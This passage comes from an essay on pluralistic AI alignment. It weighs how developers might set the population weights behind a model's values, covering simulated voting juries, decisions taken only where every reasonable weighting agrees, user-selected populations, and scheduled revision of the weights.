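*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) offers some evidence on how much the assembly's voting rule matters. Freedman tested "juries" of 30 small models, each trained to predict the preferences of one simulated person with values meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th or 21st century. The juries chose among answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from the same century, four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases. When the juries mixed the centuries,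 the rules agreed on only one of three questions.

Freedman drew 200 mixed juries for the question on marriage. A rule that repeatedly eliminates the least popular answer picked its most frequent winner in only 41 percent of the draws. A rule based on head-to-head votes picked a different answer in 80 percent. The exact figures mean little, because the people are simulated, their values are invented, and there were only three questions. But the pattern suggests that the people who set an assembly's rules have more influence when its members disagree more.

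### Acting only where reasonable weights agree

A developer could avoid choosing a single set of weights by having a system act only when every reasonable set supports the same decision. This is easy to check for majorities, because if more than half of every group supports something, more than half of any mixture of the groups does too.

In every country Pew surveyed, a majority called extramarital affairs unacceptable, so that majority holds however the countries are weighted. For homosexuality and alcohol, weighting people equally produces a small majority for "unacceptable", but weighting countries equally does not. A content filter that relied only on majorities that don't depend on the weights could use the first judgment but not the other two.

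In the chief executive example, all six models produced at least 77 percent women, well above each of the three candidate targets. The rule therefore lets an evaluator who accepts that some target applies say that women were overrepresented, without choosing among the three. In the larger test, Zheng and colleagues classified results using three tolerances for divergence. Replacing the population targets with equal categories changed 12.8 to 40.0 percent of the classifications, so most were the same under either target.

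The rule gives no answer on the questions where people disagree most, which are often the ones where a developer needs an answer. If a content filter has no answer on whether to remove a post, the post stays up, which is what one side wanted. Someone also has to say which sets of weights are reasonable. If every set counts as reasonable, a single small country with unusual opinions can block any decision. If the developer draws up a short list, people can dispute what belongs on it. Still, people may find it easier to agree that a few sets of weights are reasonable than to agree on the best one.

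### Letting users choose

Ratto and colleagues mention that a system could let users choose which population's views it reflects. For advice that mainly affects the user, this removes much of the objection that the developer is imposing values on people.

Letting users choose the values works badly when the effects fall on others. Baum gives the example of self-driving cars that let their passengers decide how fast to travel. One study found that energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how the car was programmed to drive. If only passengers choose, nobody else has any say over the pollution. A landlord who picks the values of a tenant-screening system is also choosing for the tenants.

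The developer also keeps some control by choosing which populations users can select and what the default is. Many users never change their settings, and countries that make people organ donors unless they opt out get more donors. A developer who offers 50 national populations but no religious ones, or who preselects American opinion, is still deciding whose values count and how much. User choice therefore reduces how often the developer's weights matter, but the developer still has to justify the default.

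### Revising the weights on a schedule

A developer who can't show that the first choice of weights is right can at least make it easier to correct. Freedman proposes updating a model's values regularly without retraining the whole model. The developer first uses many people's comparisons of answers to learn a small set of scoring functions, which reward qualities such as care or respect for authority. Each person then gets a profile, a few numbers that measure how much each function matters to them. When the model has to respond, a jury of these profiles ranks several possible responses, and a voting rule picks one.

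At each later update, the developer recruits new people, asks them a small number of questions and works out their numbers, leaving the scoring functions unchanged. The newest profiles join the jury and the oldest ones leave. Freedman proves a limit on how far the jury's values can be from the population's:

$$\text{tracking error} \le \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

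Here $\omega$ is the number of recent updates whose jurors remain on the jury, and $\delta$ is the most the population's values can shift between updates. If $\omega$ is 5 and $\delta$ is 0.02, outdated jurors add at most 0.04 to the error. Keeping only the newest jurors removes this part of the error but leaves a smaller jury, which increases the sampling error.

The limit assumes that the developer recruits people at random from the right population, so it can't show which population is right. It also measures values only by the original scoring functions. If people start to care about something those functions don't capture, such as the welfare of AI systems, the jury can't represent it until the developer learns new functions. Freedman's jury chooses one answer each time, so a developer who wanted a distributional target would have to replace the vote with a random draw among the jurors.

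Regular updates can leave an unfair choice of population in place indefinitely. If a developer surveys only Americans, repeating the survey every year will track changes in American opinion without including anyone else. Each update should therefore include a review of the population and weights, and people outside the current population need a way to argue for their inclusion. Women without the vote could argue publicly for inclusion to the men who had it. An excluded group is much less likely to succeed if the developer alone decides whether to hear it, so someone else should have the power to call and conduct the review.
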